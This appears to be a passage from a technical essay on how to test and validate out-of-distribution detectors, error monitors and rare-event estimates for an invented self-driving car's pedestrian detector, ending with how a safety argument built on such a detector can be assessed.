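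The method assumes that events are independent and their probabilities stay the same. If two cars drove in convoy and both logged everything, no kind of event would appear only once and the estimate would be 0%, although just as much would remain unseen. A new fashion or a new type of scooter changes the probabilities. The log must also record every kind of event equally reliably. If the monitor selects what is logged, the estimate leaves out whatever the monitor can't detect as unusual.

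The answer depends on how finely the team divides events into kinds. If it splits "animal costume" into bears, rabbits and lions, more kinds will appear only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (*Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026) found a related effect in recordings of human movement. As they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity, a larger share of the data fell into categories with too few examples.

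Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method and report that about 95% of what a system encounters in use falls into categories with fewer than five examples. However, they calculated this from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any category that nobody has recorded. The figure therefore describes categories with few examples and excludes unseen ones.

### Collecting rare cases on purpose

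The team could film 299 unusual people in a few weeks by visiting carnivals, building sites and fancy-dress shops, instead of waiting for 30 million encounters. It would then use ordinary driving to estimate how common such people are, and the footage to estimate how often the monitor misses them. Betschinske and colleagues describe a split of this kind, in which the chances of error add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence give at least 95% confidence together.

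This works only if the collected examples have the same mix of kinds as the road. Suppose the monitor catches all 299, and the team chose them in the right proportions from the kinds in its log. The 1% limit then covers the 88% of unusual events that belong to known kinds. The test provides no evidence about the other 12%, and in the worst case the monitor would miss all of them. The overall limit would be

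$$0.88 \times 1\% + 0.12 \times 100\% \approx 12.9\%$$

and collecting more examples of the known kinds could never bring it below 12%.

The team might also look for cases on routes where its cars have often made errors. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that calculated how much test driving this would save. They also warn that a route may correlate with failures without causing them, which would make it questionable to reduce test driving on that basis.

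In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) proposes that engineers divide the ODD into scenarios, assess the hazards of each, and deliberately collect training data until they have covered every scenario well, with more samples where the risk is greater. Machine-learning teams usually just gather data from as many sources as they can, and often use data collected for another purpose. Learning theory then guarantees accuracy only on inputs from the same distribution as that data. If the system mostly operates in a region that the data barely cover, its errors there can be arbitrarily large.

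The proposal includes a check on how the model behaves between neighbouring training examples *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. Engineers blend the two in every proportion α and find the largest gap between the model's output *f* and a straight line:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \left| f(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2) - \big(\alpha f(x_1) + (1-\alpha) f(x_2)\big) \right|$$

If the pedestrian detector gives two similar images scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the halfway blend should score about 0.8. A score of 0.3 would be a reason to collect more examples of that kind. For photographs, though, a halfway blend looks like a double exposure rather than a scene between the two. Dietterich also notes that the known methods for this calculation may not scale.

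I think covering each listed scenario is the right way to collect training data, because even rare scenarios then get enough examples. But this can't show that the list is complete. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe scenarios in a way that covers every real-world influence. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) likewise calls it impossible to anticipate all rare cases, and notes that ISO 21448 still requires manufacturers to determine how much these cases contribute to the remaining risk.

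### Simulating rare events

With importance sampling, a team simulates rare events far more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of a scene and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator, the estimated miss rate is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{miss in run } i] \, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where the bold 1 counts a miss as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a costume, but the simulator puts a costume on every second one. Each costumed person then counts for 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If the detector misses 50 of 500 costumed people in 1,000 runs, costumes account for one miss in a million encounters. The team would need about 50 million real encounters to see 50 such misses.

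The correction is only as accurate as *p*(*x*). If costumes are ten times as common as *p*(*x*) implies, the estimate is ten times too low, and the error can't be detected from the simulation. Kinds of events missing from the simulator contribute nothing to the estimate.

Other methods search for failures directly. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the researchers added noise to that vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. With random noise, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. A search method that learns by trial and error what noise leads to a crash produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Another, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found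 so far, produced nine collisions in 300 runs.

The methods deliberately search for failures, so these percentages are not accident rates. By the 3/*p* rule, the 2,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15% under random noise. The first method also tends to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly, so its roughly 280 collisions may amount to very few independent examples. Warner and colleagues class four of the second method's nine collisions as beyond the truck's braking power and five as planner failures.

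The study is good evidence that a guided search can find failures that random testing misses. But it covers only one manoeuvre and one kind of error, noise in the position of the nearest vehicle. The researchers also assumed how large the noise could be rather than measuring it on a real sensor. A search over position noise would not discover that the truck fails to recognise a horse-drawn float.

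Subset simulation breaks a rare event into steps that are each more common. If one run in ten brings the car within five metres of a person, one in ten of those brings it within two metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, then the collision rate is one in 1,000. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but they see scenarios with very many variables as a key limitation.

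Estimates of very rare events are easier to trust when the probabilities are known. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a generative model will produce certain outputs, some as rare as one in a billion, and compares the results with independently estimated reference values. The model defines the probability of each output, but no one has such a model for everything that may appear on a street.

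### Generating artificial OOD images

Image generators can produce thousands of out-of-distribution (OOD) examples with little effort. Hodge and colleagues review several methods. One generates samples just outside the range of the training data, another draws unfamiliar objects into images, and a third blurs the known objects out of a picture, leaving only the background. Developers use such images mainly to train OOD detectors.

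Testing a monitor on generated images of unusual scenes assumes that it responds to them as it would to real ones. A generator may leave the same faint traces in every image, and a monitor can learn to detect these traces instead of anything unusual about the scene. The images are also not independent, so 10,000 images generated from ten written descriptions are closer to ten examples than to 10,000.

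People also have to decide what to generate. A designer who has never thought of someone carrying a large mirror across the road won't ask for that example. Scenario lists and simulators have the same weakness, since they cover the surprises that people can imagine. Generating samples near the edge of the training data relies less on imagination, but real surprises may lie elsewhere.

### Reliability models and prior knowledge

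An operational profile describes how likely each input is when the system is in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use one to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i \, \lambda_i$$

where *Op<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the error rate within that cell. They estimate the first from a data set and the second by running the classifier on many slight variations of an input. A cell that receives 2% of inputs and has an error rate of 10% adds 0.2 percentage points to the total.

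The method makes good use of limited data because every recorded input also provides evidence about its neighbours. But it relies on the data set reflecting real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, because developers often balance their training data so that rare categories appear as often as common ones.

Cells without any data are a harder problem because nobody knows their correct labels. An example where each input is just two numbers has 62,500 cells. In each empty cell, the method treats the classifier's most common answer as the correct label, which assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. If the classifier is consistently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of input, the method will count its wrong answers as correct. Photographs have far too many cells to examine, so the version for images evaluates only a sample of cells around recorded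 images. It therefore leaves out kinds of images that nobody has recorded.

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of examples by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the team believes before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all miss rates as equally likely, the monitor still needs about 300 clean examples. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to very low rates, reduces this to about 190. A more favourable prior can reduce the number much further. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a method that includes prior confidence in the vehicle requires 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 275 million for the classical calculation.

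The prior therefore replaces 206 million miles of driving and must itself be supported by evidence. Betschinske and colleagues find no standard way to turn expert knowledge or experience with earlier cars into a prior, and they note that even a small software change can alter a system's behaviour considerably. The earlier cars' record is especially weak evidence for inputs unlike any those cars encountered.

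### Data from cars on the road

Customers' cars encounter unexpected situations without anyone having to imagine them first. If 100,000 cars each pass 300 pedestrians a day, they have 30 million encounters daily, about 300 of them out-of-distribution. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that a manufacturer can record unexpected driver takeovers and emergency reactions only in end users' cars.

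*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many kinds of rare triggering event, finding enough of them before the cars are released may cost too much. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore expects some of these hazards to remain after release, and notes that the safety standard UL 4600 requires manufacturers to use feedback from the field to find and reduce them.

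The manufacturer can't simply pool data from different car models, because a different camera, or the same camera mounted higher, may change what the detector misses.

The fleet also can't upload every image. If it uploads only those that the monitor flags, the team will again see none of the monitor's misses. A monitor with 95% sensitivity misses 15 of the 300 OOD encounters in a day, and these are scattered among the 28.5 million images it did not flag. If the team labels a random million of those images, it has only about a 41% chance of finding at least one miss.

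Cars can also upload images after hard braking or a driver takeover, which will reveal some of the misses. Dietterich suggests counting near misses too, including those that ordinary records would hide. For example, a car may stay the required two metres from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumped back. To recognise this as a near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking.

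## Whether out-of-distribution detectors catch the model's errors

An OOD detector that flags 95% of OOD inputs prevents few accidents if most of the pedestrian detector's errors happen on other inputs. Suppose the team assembles a deliberately difficult test set of 10,000 images with one pedestrian in each. By the team's written definition, 1,000 are OOD and 9,000 are familiar. The pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian in 400 of the OOD images and 450 of the familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would reject exactly the 1,000 OOD images, which would catch 400 of the 850 errors, or 47%, and discard 600 correct outputs.

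Suppose another monitor also rejects 1,000 images, but only 550 of them are OOD.

| | Perfect OOD detector | Other monitor |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images rejected | 1,000 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 |
| Familiar images rejected | 0 of 9,000 | 450 of 9,000 |
| Errors caught | 400 of 850 (47%) | 650 of 850 (76%) |
| Correct outputs discarded | 600 | 350 |

The other monitor is a poor OOD detector, but it catches far more errors and discards fewer correct outputs.

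Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where Ω(*x*) is the right answer for input *x*. Every other input is out-of-model-scope, and an ideal monitor rejects all of those and nothing else. The scope belongs to one particular model, so it changes when the team retrains the detector. The boundary between familiar and OOD inputs depends only on the task and the training data.

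### How detectors calculate a score

Guérin and colleagues point out that OOD detectors and error monitors usually work the same way and differ only in how researchers evaluate them. Both calculate a score for each input, and most reject the input if the score falls below a threshold.

The simplest scores use the model's confidence in its own output. A classifier gives each class *c* a probability, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these:

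$$s(x) = \max_c \, p(y=c \mid x)$$

If the probabilities are 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.07 for "cyclist" and 0.03 for "neither", the score is 0.90. But when a pedestrian detector misses a person, there is no box and so no confidence score. The team would have to score the best candidate box that the detector discarded, or the whole image. The studies in this section avoid the problem by testing classifiers, which label every image.

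Other methods measure distance in feature space. Before a network chooses a class, it turns the image into a list of numbers *e*(*x*), its features. The Mahalanobis score compares these with the average features μ<sub>c</sub> of each class in the training data:

$$s(x) = -\min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. With a single feature, an image three standard deviations from the nearest class average scores −9. The KNN method uses the distance to nearby training examples instead.

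Reconstruction methods train a network *g* to compress familiar images and rebuild them, then measure how badly it rebuilds a new one:

$$s(x) = -\lVert x - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Reconstruction methods flag images that the network rebuilds poorly, in the hope that these are the unfamiliar ones. Density methods score an image *x* by its log density, *s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*), which depends on the scale we use to describe the image.

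A more accurate density can make a worse detector. Li and colleagues, whose 2025 paper argues that OOD detectors answer the wrong questions, give an example in which each input is one number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2. A detector using the correct density scores −2 and +2 as equally suspicious, although +2 is far more likely to be OOD. A detector using a wrong density centred far below 0 scores larger numbers as more suspicious, which is the best possible ranking. It ranks an OOD input as more suspicious than a familiar one 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the detector using the correct density.

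### Thresholds, AUROC and the false-positive rate

Engineers commonly set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With 9,000 familiar images, the team sorts the scores and puts the threshold just above the 450th lowest. If 300 of the 1,000 OOD images score above the threshold, the false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity is 30%. The "positives" here are familiar inputs, so a false positive is an OOD input that the monitor lets through. Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their false positives are familiar inputs that the monitor flags. Readers need to check which convention a paper uses before comparing its figures with those of other papers.

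AUROC, here the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD one, doesn't require a threshold, but two monitors with the same AUROC can behave very differently. Suppose one monitor scores 90% of OOD inputs below every familiar input and the other 10% above every familiar input. Its AUROC is 0.90, and at the usual threshold it lets through 10% of OOD inputs. A second monitor with the same AUROC, whose scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, lets through about 43%. Engineers can catch more OOD inputs with the second monitor by accepting more false alarms, but they can't catch the last 10% with the first monitor without rejecting every familiar input.

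Both measures work equally well for errors. The team only has to replace "familiar" and "OOD" with "correct" and "wrong". This requires labelled test images, which the team already has.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how well a perfect OOD detector would work if used in place of an error detector. They took three standard image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, with small changes designed to make the network fail. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect detector and count the errors it missed.

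The perfect detector did best with new classes. A classifier can't be right about a class it has no label for, so every rejection of an OOD image was justified. The detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most of these scenarios, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. With distorted and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also discarded many correct outputs. For example, brightening the images reduced one classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. Rejecting all the brighter images as OOD would discard about four correct answers for every error caught.

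These figures depend on how many OOD images the test contains. If a share α of inputs is OOD, and the model's error rates are *e*<sub>out</sub> on those and *e*<sub>in</sub> on the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{\alpha \, e_{\text{out}}}{\alpha \, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{in}}}$$

In the invented test set, α is 10% and the error rates are 40% on OOD inputs and 5% on the others, so a perfect OOD detector would catch 47% of the errors. On the road, where perhaps one pedestrian in 100,000 is OOD, the pedestrian detector might miss 40% of those and 0.2% of the others. A perfect OOD detector would then catch about one error in 500, so the manufacturer couldn't claim that it catches most of them. It might still be worth having, because an unusual costume can cause the pedestrian detector to miss someone in image after image, and consecutive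 misses are the dangerous ones.

The two ways of evaluating monitors can also rank them differently. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects an image if its features fall outside boxes drawn around the features of the training images. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but the OOD results didn't show this advantage.

Focusing on errors also led to a small improvement in how the monitor is trained. Images that the network misclassifies are usually included when teaching the monitor what is safe. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When such images were left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%. About 68% of its rejections were justified in both cases.

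### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the input

Li and colleagues make a more basic criticism, doubting that most detectors can recognise OOD inputs at all. A distance score measures whether the features look unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which of its known labels applies. Neither score necessarily changes when an input comes from outside the training distribution.

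In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. Its task hadn't required it to separate dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned to, and the dogs' features were almost the same as the cats'. The Mahalanobis score, which uses these features to detect out-of-distribution inputs, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Confidence scores can be low for familiar images and high for OOD ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. Networks trained on ImageNet give these familiar photographs low confidence scores. The scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On average across 14 networks, the confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images.

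Several common remedies don't solve the problem. One is to estimate how unsure the model is about its own parameters, for example by training several copies and seeing where they disagree. That uncertainty shrinks as the familiar training data grows, but OOD inputs don't become any rarer. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training data grew. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

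However, part of this criticism applies only if the aim is to detect OOD inputs. If a photograph shows both a desk and a lamp, and the model gives the two labels similar probabilities, flagging the photograph is a mistake for an OOD detector. It may still be correct for an error monitor, since the model is more likely to give an answer that the test counts as wrong. The confident errors are more serious. If a model classifies a dog as a cat with high confidence, and its features for the image also resemble those of a cat, neither kind of score will flag the error.

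### Tests on 56 networks with the same design

If confidence scores are partly error detectors, perhaps other OOD detectors are too. An earlier study suggested that these detectors mostly recognise familiar images that the model gets right, and confuse the ones it gets wrong with OOD images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this with 21 detectors, eight OOD sets and 56 networks that had the same design and ImageNet training images but different training methods. The table gives the average AUROC of three detectors for different comparisons. GRAM uses statistics of the signals in many layers of the network.

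| | Correct against wrong, familiar images only | Correct familiar images against OOD | Wrong familiar images against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The detectors do more than flag the model's mistakes, and some of them respond to unfamiliarity itself. GRAM separates misclassified familiar images from OOD images just as well as it separates correctly classified ones from OOD images. If the detectors only flagged mistakes, they couldn't tell a misclassified familiar image from an OOD one, and the last column would be close to 0.5.

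The same result makes GRAM alone a poor choice for catching errors. On familiar images, it is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas MSP does this fairly well. MSP's low figure in the last column matters little here, because an error monitor should reject both kinds of image anyway.

All the OOD sets in this study contain things outside the network's known classes, so accepting any of those images means accepting an error. But when people wear carnival costumes, as in the invented team's images, the person detector should still find them and sometimes does. The study therefore doesn't show how many correct outputs the OOD detectors would discard on images like those.

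Krumpl and colleagues also found that a detector's performance depended heavily on how the network was trained. The pairing of detector and training method explained about 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. OOD detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, and got slightly worse above that. A team that retrains its pedestrian detector with a better method should therefore test the monitor again, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed.

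### Combining two scores

Since MSP and GRAM have different strengths, a monitor could use one score for errors on familiar inputs and another for OOD inputs. A different team, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluated this idea. Their rule accepts an output only if both scores are high enough:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

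They used MSP for *s*<sub>ID</sub> and tried many OOD detectors for the other score. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and gets right. The table gives F1 for MSP alone and for the best pair of scores. "Near" OOD images resemble the familiar ones, while "far" ones look quite different, such as handwritten digits among photographs.

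| Familiar images | Near OOD: MSP alone | Near OOD: best pair | Far OOD: MSP alone | Far OOD: best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.42 | 67.67 | 57.03 | 59.16 |
| ImageNet | 70.55 | 70.70 | 79.05 | 79.60 |

These gains are small, especially for near OOD images. They also look more consistent than they are, because the calculation chooses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images. It can ignore the second score by setting that score's threshold low enough to accept everything, so two scores can never do worse than one. Another measure, which averages the risk over many thresholds, shows larger gains on far OOD images, where the averaged risk falls by about 15% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on ImageNet.

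This scoring counts every accepted OOD image as an error. That is right for handwritten digits, but the pedestrian team should count the output as correct when the pedestrian detector finds a person in a costume.

### When the model is confident and wrong

OOD detection is most useful where the model's confidence gives no warning. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical data sets, covering tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans. One of their classifiers identifies instruments in videos of human gallbladder surgery. When it labelled something a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in familiar images but 94% in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had never seen.

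On the pig videos, detectors based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than guessing, so reversing their rankings would have worked better. Across the three medical fields, MSP, which uses only the output, averaged 0.53 on near OOD images. The Mahalanobis score, which uses features, reached 0.79, and ViM, which combines features with the output, reached 0.81. On ordinary photographs, however, output-based methods tended to do better than feature-based ones. Since the ranking depends on the type of image, an engineer choosing a monitor for pedestrians would need to test it on pedestrians.

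A version of the Mahalanobis score that uses many layers of the network had the best average, 0.96, but the researchers warn that this figure may be misleading. The method was nearly perfect when the images came from a different scanner and showed a different type of cell from another species. It did much worse when the cells were different but the scanner and laboratory were the same. It apparently responds largely to the image's appearance, which early layers register. Its setup also used example OOD images to choose each layer's weight.

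Some of the detection failures in the benchmark might not matter for error monitoring. Even the detector with the best average performance had trouble recognising frames with moderate surgical smoke. The smoke often drifted across parts of the picture without instruments, where it had little relevance to the classifier's task. A detector that fails to flag such smoke scores lower on OOD detection even if the classifier still names the instrument correctly.

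OOD detection also needs no labels during operation. Nobody in the car can label a pedestrian the software has just missed, but the monitor can still compare each image with the training data. If the share of flagged images rises from 2% to 10% after the manufacturer starts selling in a new city, engineers can investigate before anyone has counted the errors there. Confidence scores don't need labels either, but in a case like the pig videos they might suggest that performance had improved.

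Judging monitors only by how well they detect errors also has a limit, because the team can count errors only in images it has labelled, and those come from situations it has already thought of or met. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection. The team should keep collecting strange images even if it no longer aims to detect strangeness itself.

### When OOD detection can be learned at all

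An OOD detector learns only from familiar examples, and earlier theory was very pessimistic about when this can be enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* finds more favourable cases by distinguishing two kinds of success. Detection is "uniformly learnable" if a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every distribution considered. It is "non-uniformly learnable" if the learner always succeeds with enough examples, but the number it needs depends on the distribution and has no fixed limit.

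| What we assume about familiar and OOD inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
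| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without holes or dents) | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

The first assumption isn't enough. Suppose each input is a number and all the familiar examples so far lie between 0 and 1. However many we collect, there are gaps between them, and we can't tell from the examples whether a gap belongs to the familiar region or contains OOD inputs.

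If familiar and OOD inputs are guaranteed to be more than a distance τ apart, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest, without ever accepting an OOD input. At first it rejects many familiar inputs, but as training examples accumulate, the accepted regions expand to cover nearly all of these inputs.

Covering the familiar region can take an enormous number of examples. If the region is ten times as wide as τ, we need roughly ten examples in one dimension, 100 in two and 10<sup>100</sup> in 100 dimensions. Real data may occupy only a small part of such a space. The paper suggests that detectors work in practice because real distributions have convenient properties like this, but nobody has shown that street scenes do. The gap is missing for the dogs whose features overlapped with the cats', at least in the features that the network had learned.

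The theorems are about distinguishing familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones, so even a detector that met all their conditions would miss every error the model makes on familiar inputs.

### Choosing a threshold for threats nobody has seen

A good score is of little use with a bad threshold, and the best threshold depends on inputs that the team doesn't have yet. Li, Sha and colleagues show how much a poorly chosen threshold can worsen detection. Their OOD detector here was ReAct, which limits unusually strong signals in the network before calculating its score. They used CIFAR-100 photographs as familiar images and chose their thresholds with CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD images, then tested the same thresholds with handwritten digits as the OOD images.

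| Rule | F1 with the thresholds chosen beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

At the thresholds chosen beforehand, using both scores instead of one improved results by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Choosing those thresholds with the wrong kind of OOD image made results 2.8 to 5.9 points worse. For the combined rule, the CIFAR-10 images led to an MSP threshold of 0.927, but 0.371 would have been best for the test.

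Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, designed a large experiment around this problem, with 24 monitors and nine threats such as new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. For each threat in turn, they compare four sets of images for choosing the threshold. If the threat were a scratched lens, the sets for the pedestrian detector would be:

| Images used to choose the threshold | What the team is assumed to know |
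|---|---|
| Familiar images only | Nothing about any threat |
| Familiar images and scratched lenses | The threat it will meet |
| Familiar images, snow, costumes and other threats | Some threats, but not the one it will meet |
| All of these | The threat it will meet, among others |

The test always uses familiar images and scratched lenses that the team did not use to set the threshold. If the threshold works much better when the team has seen examples of scratched lenses, a published result that relied on such examples overstates how well the detector catches unexpected inputs. Dang and colleagues point out that developers who have examples of a threat would normally train the model on them, so the realistic cases are those where developers have no examples.

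The measure a team optimises when setting the threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds that maximised F1 for rejecting errors. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every input. This can happen when the model gets most of the tuning images wrong. Suppose it gets 800 of 1,000 wrong, and a sensible threshold rejects 640 of those outputs along with 40 of the 200 correct ones. The F1 for that threshold is 0.86, but rejecting everything gives 0.89.

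One solution is to balance the numbers of right and wrong outputs. Another is to maximise the geometric mean of two shares, the errors that the monitor rejects and the correct outputs that it accepts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{640}{800} \times \frac{160}{200}} = 0.8$$

A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct outputs, so it scores zero.

### Testing a monitor on the pedestrian detector

The pedestrian team can use the same approach for its candidate causes. It chooses the threshold using familiar images and every OOD condition except costumes, then tests the monitor on costumes. Next it leaves out scratched lenses, and so on. The team has to keep the condition being tested out of every stage of the monitor's development, including the choice of method and settings. Krumpl, Li, Sha, Gutbrod and their colleagues all used some OOD images to tune their detectors' settings, which is reasonable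 for comparing methods but probably makes unexpected inputs look easier to detect than they are.

Suppose a team applies this procedure to the second monitor from the start of this section. The team counts the monitor's results separately for each condition, and assigns images with several conditions by a rule it wrote in advance.

| Condition | Images | Errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs discarded |
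|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched lens (OOD) | 600 | 360 | 340 (94%) | 190 of 240 |
| Carnival costume (OOD) | 400 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 10 of 360 |
| Legs hidden (familiar) | 750 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 90 of 450 |
| Everything else (familiar) | 8,250 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 60 of 8,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 850 | 650 (76%) | 350 of 9,150 |

Without the scratched lenses, the share of errors the monitor catches falls from 76% to 63% (310 of 490). The monitor catches only a quarter of the errors on people in costumes, though with 40 such errors, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 41%. A single AUROC for all 1,000 OOD images would not show this weakness.

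The team should compare these figures with those of simpler monitors that reject the same number of images. Rejecting 1,000 images at random would catch about 85 errors. A monitor that uses only the detector's own scores would probably catch many more, and Li, Sha and colleagues found MSP hard to beat. If that simple monitor catches 640 errors, the more complicated one adds very little overall, but it may still be worth having if the detector's scores don't flag the additional errors it catches.

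These counts still don't show what the monitor responds to. All the costumed people in the test might have come from one evening parade, and the monitor might be reacting to the darkness. The team can check this by running the monitor on pairs of scenes that differ only in the costume, like the umbrella pairs it used to test the detector. If the alarm stays on without the costume, the monitor may not flag a costumed person at noon.

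## Writing and judging a safety argument that relies on detection

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented car wants an OOD detector to be its last protection against missed pedestrians. Its safety argument has three premises:

1. The hazardous errors that remain come from OOD inputs.
2. The OOD detector flags those inputs.
3. After an alarm, the car does something safe, and does it in time.

A hazardous error here means missing a person in so many consecutive images that the tracking software and the radar cannot compensate. It becomes a failure unless the OOD detector catches it. Many failures harm nobody because the person stays on the pavement, but the car would not have braked if they had stepped out.

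### How an assessor can attack each premise

The premise that this car's remaining errors come from OOD inputs is doubtful. By the earlier calculation, even a perfect OOD detector would catch only about one in 500 of the pedestrians missed on the road. The premise can still hold if tracking and radar deal with nearly all the misses on familiar people. To support a limit of one hazardous error in ten million familiar encounters, the manufacturer would need about 30 million such encounters without a hazardous error. An assessor might start with people whose legs are hidden, because they are familiar, the pedestrian detector misses 40% of them, and the misses are likely to be consecutive.

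The second premise depends on *d*, the share of *error-causing* OOD inputs that the detector flags, but manufacturers may be tempted to report the share of all OOD inputs that it flags. In the invented test of 10,000 images, the monitor caught 340 of 360 errors due to scratched lenses and 10 of 40 errors on people in costumes, so *d* was 350/400, or 87.5%. If the two conditions caused equal numbers of hazardous errors on the road, *d* would be only about 60%. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations in which a function performs consistently poorly. An assessor should therefore ask for the results by condition and recalculate *d* for other mixes of conditions.

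The third premise concerns the fallback, which might be to slow down, hand over to the driver, switch to a simpler algorithm or pull over. Track tests with artificial alarms can show whether the car does this safely, but they have to include the delay before a real alarm. Sämann and Gross, for example, had to average over 50 images to separate their OOD images from the others completely. At 30 images a second that takes 1.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres. A person first visible at 40 metres is then 17 metres away. Based on the stopping distances in the stop-sign study described earlier, the car needs about 14 metres to brake on dry asphalt and about 41 on wet. The alarm therefore comes just in time on a dry road, but on a wet one even an instant alarm would be slightly too late, so the car would have to drive more slowly in the rain from the start.

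False alarms limit the choice of fallback. If the detector raises a false alarm for one in twenty pedestrians, the car can't brake hard each time without endangering the people behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that runtime checks and the actions they trigger can introduce new hazards. A gentler fallback avoids some of these hazards but may not stop the car in time.

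### Calculating the total risk

The premises combine into a failure rate per encounter:

$$\text{risk} = p_{\text{in}} \, e_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{ood}} \, e_{\text{ood}} \, (1-d)$$

Here *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>ood</sub> are the shares of familiar and OOD encounters, and *e*<sub>in</sub> and *e*<sub>ood</sub> are the probabilities of a hazardous error in each. The formula assumes that the fallback always works and that alarms on familiar inputs prevent no hazardous errors.

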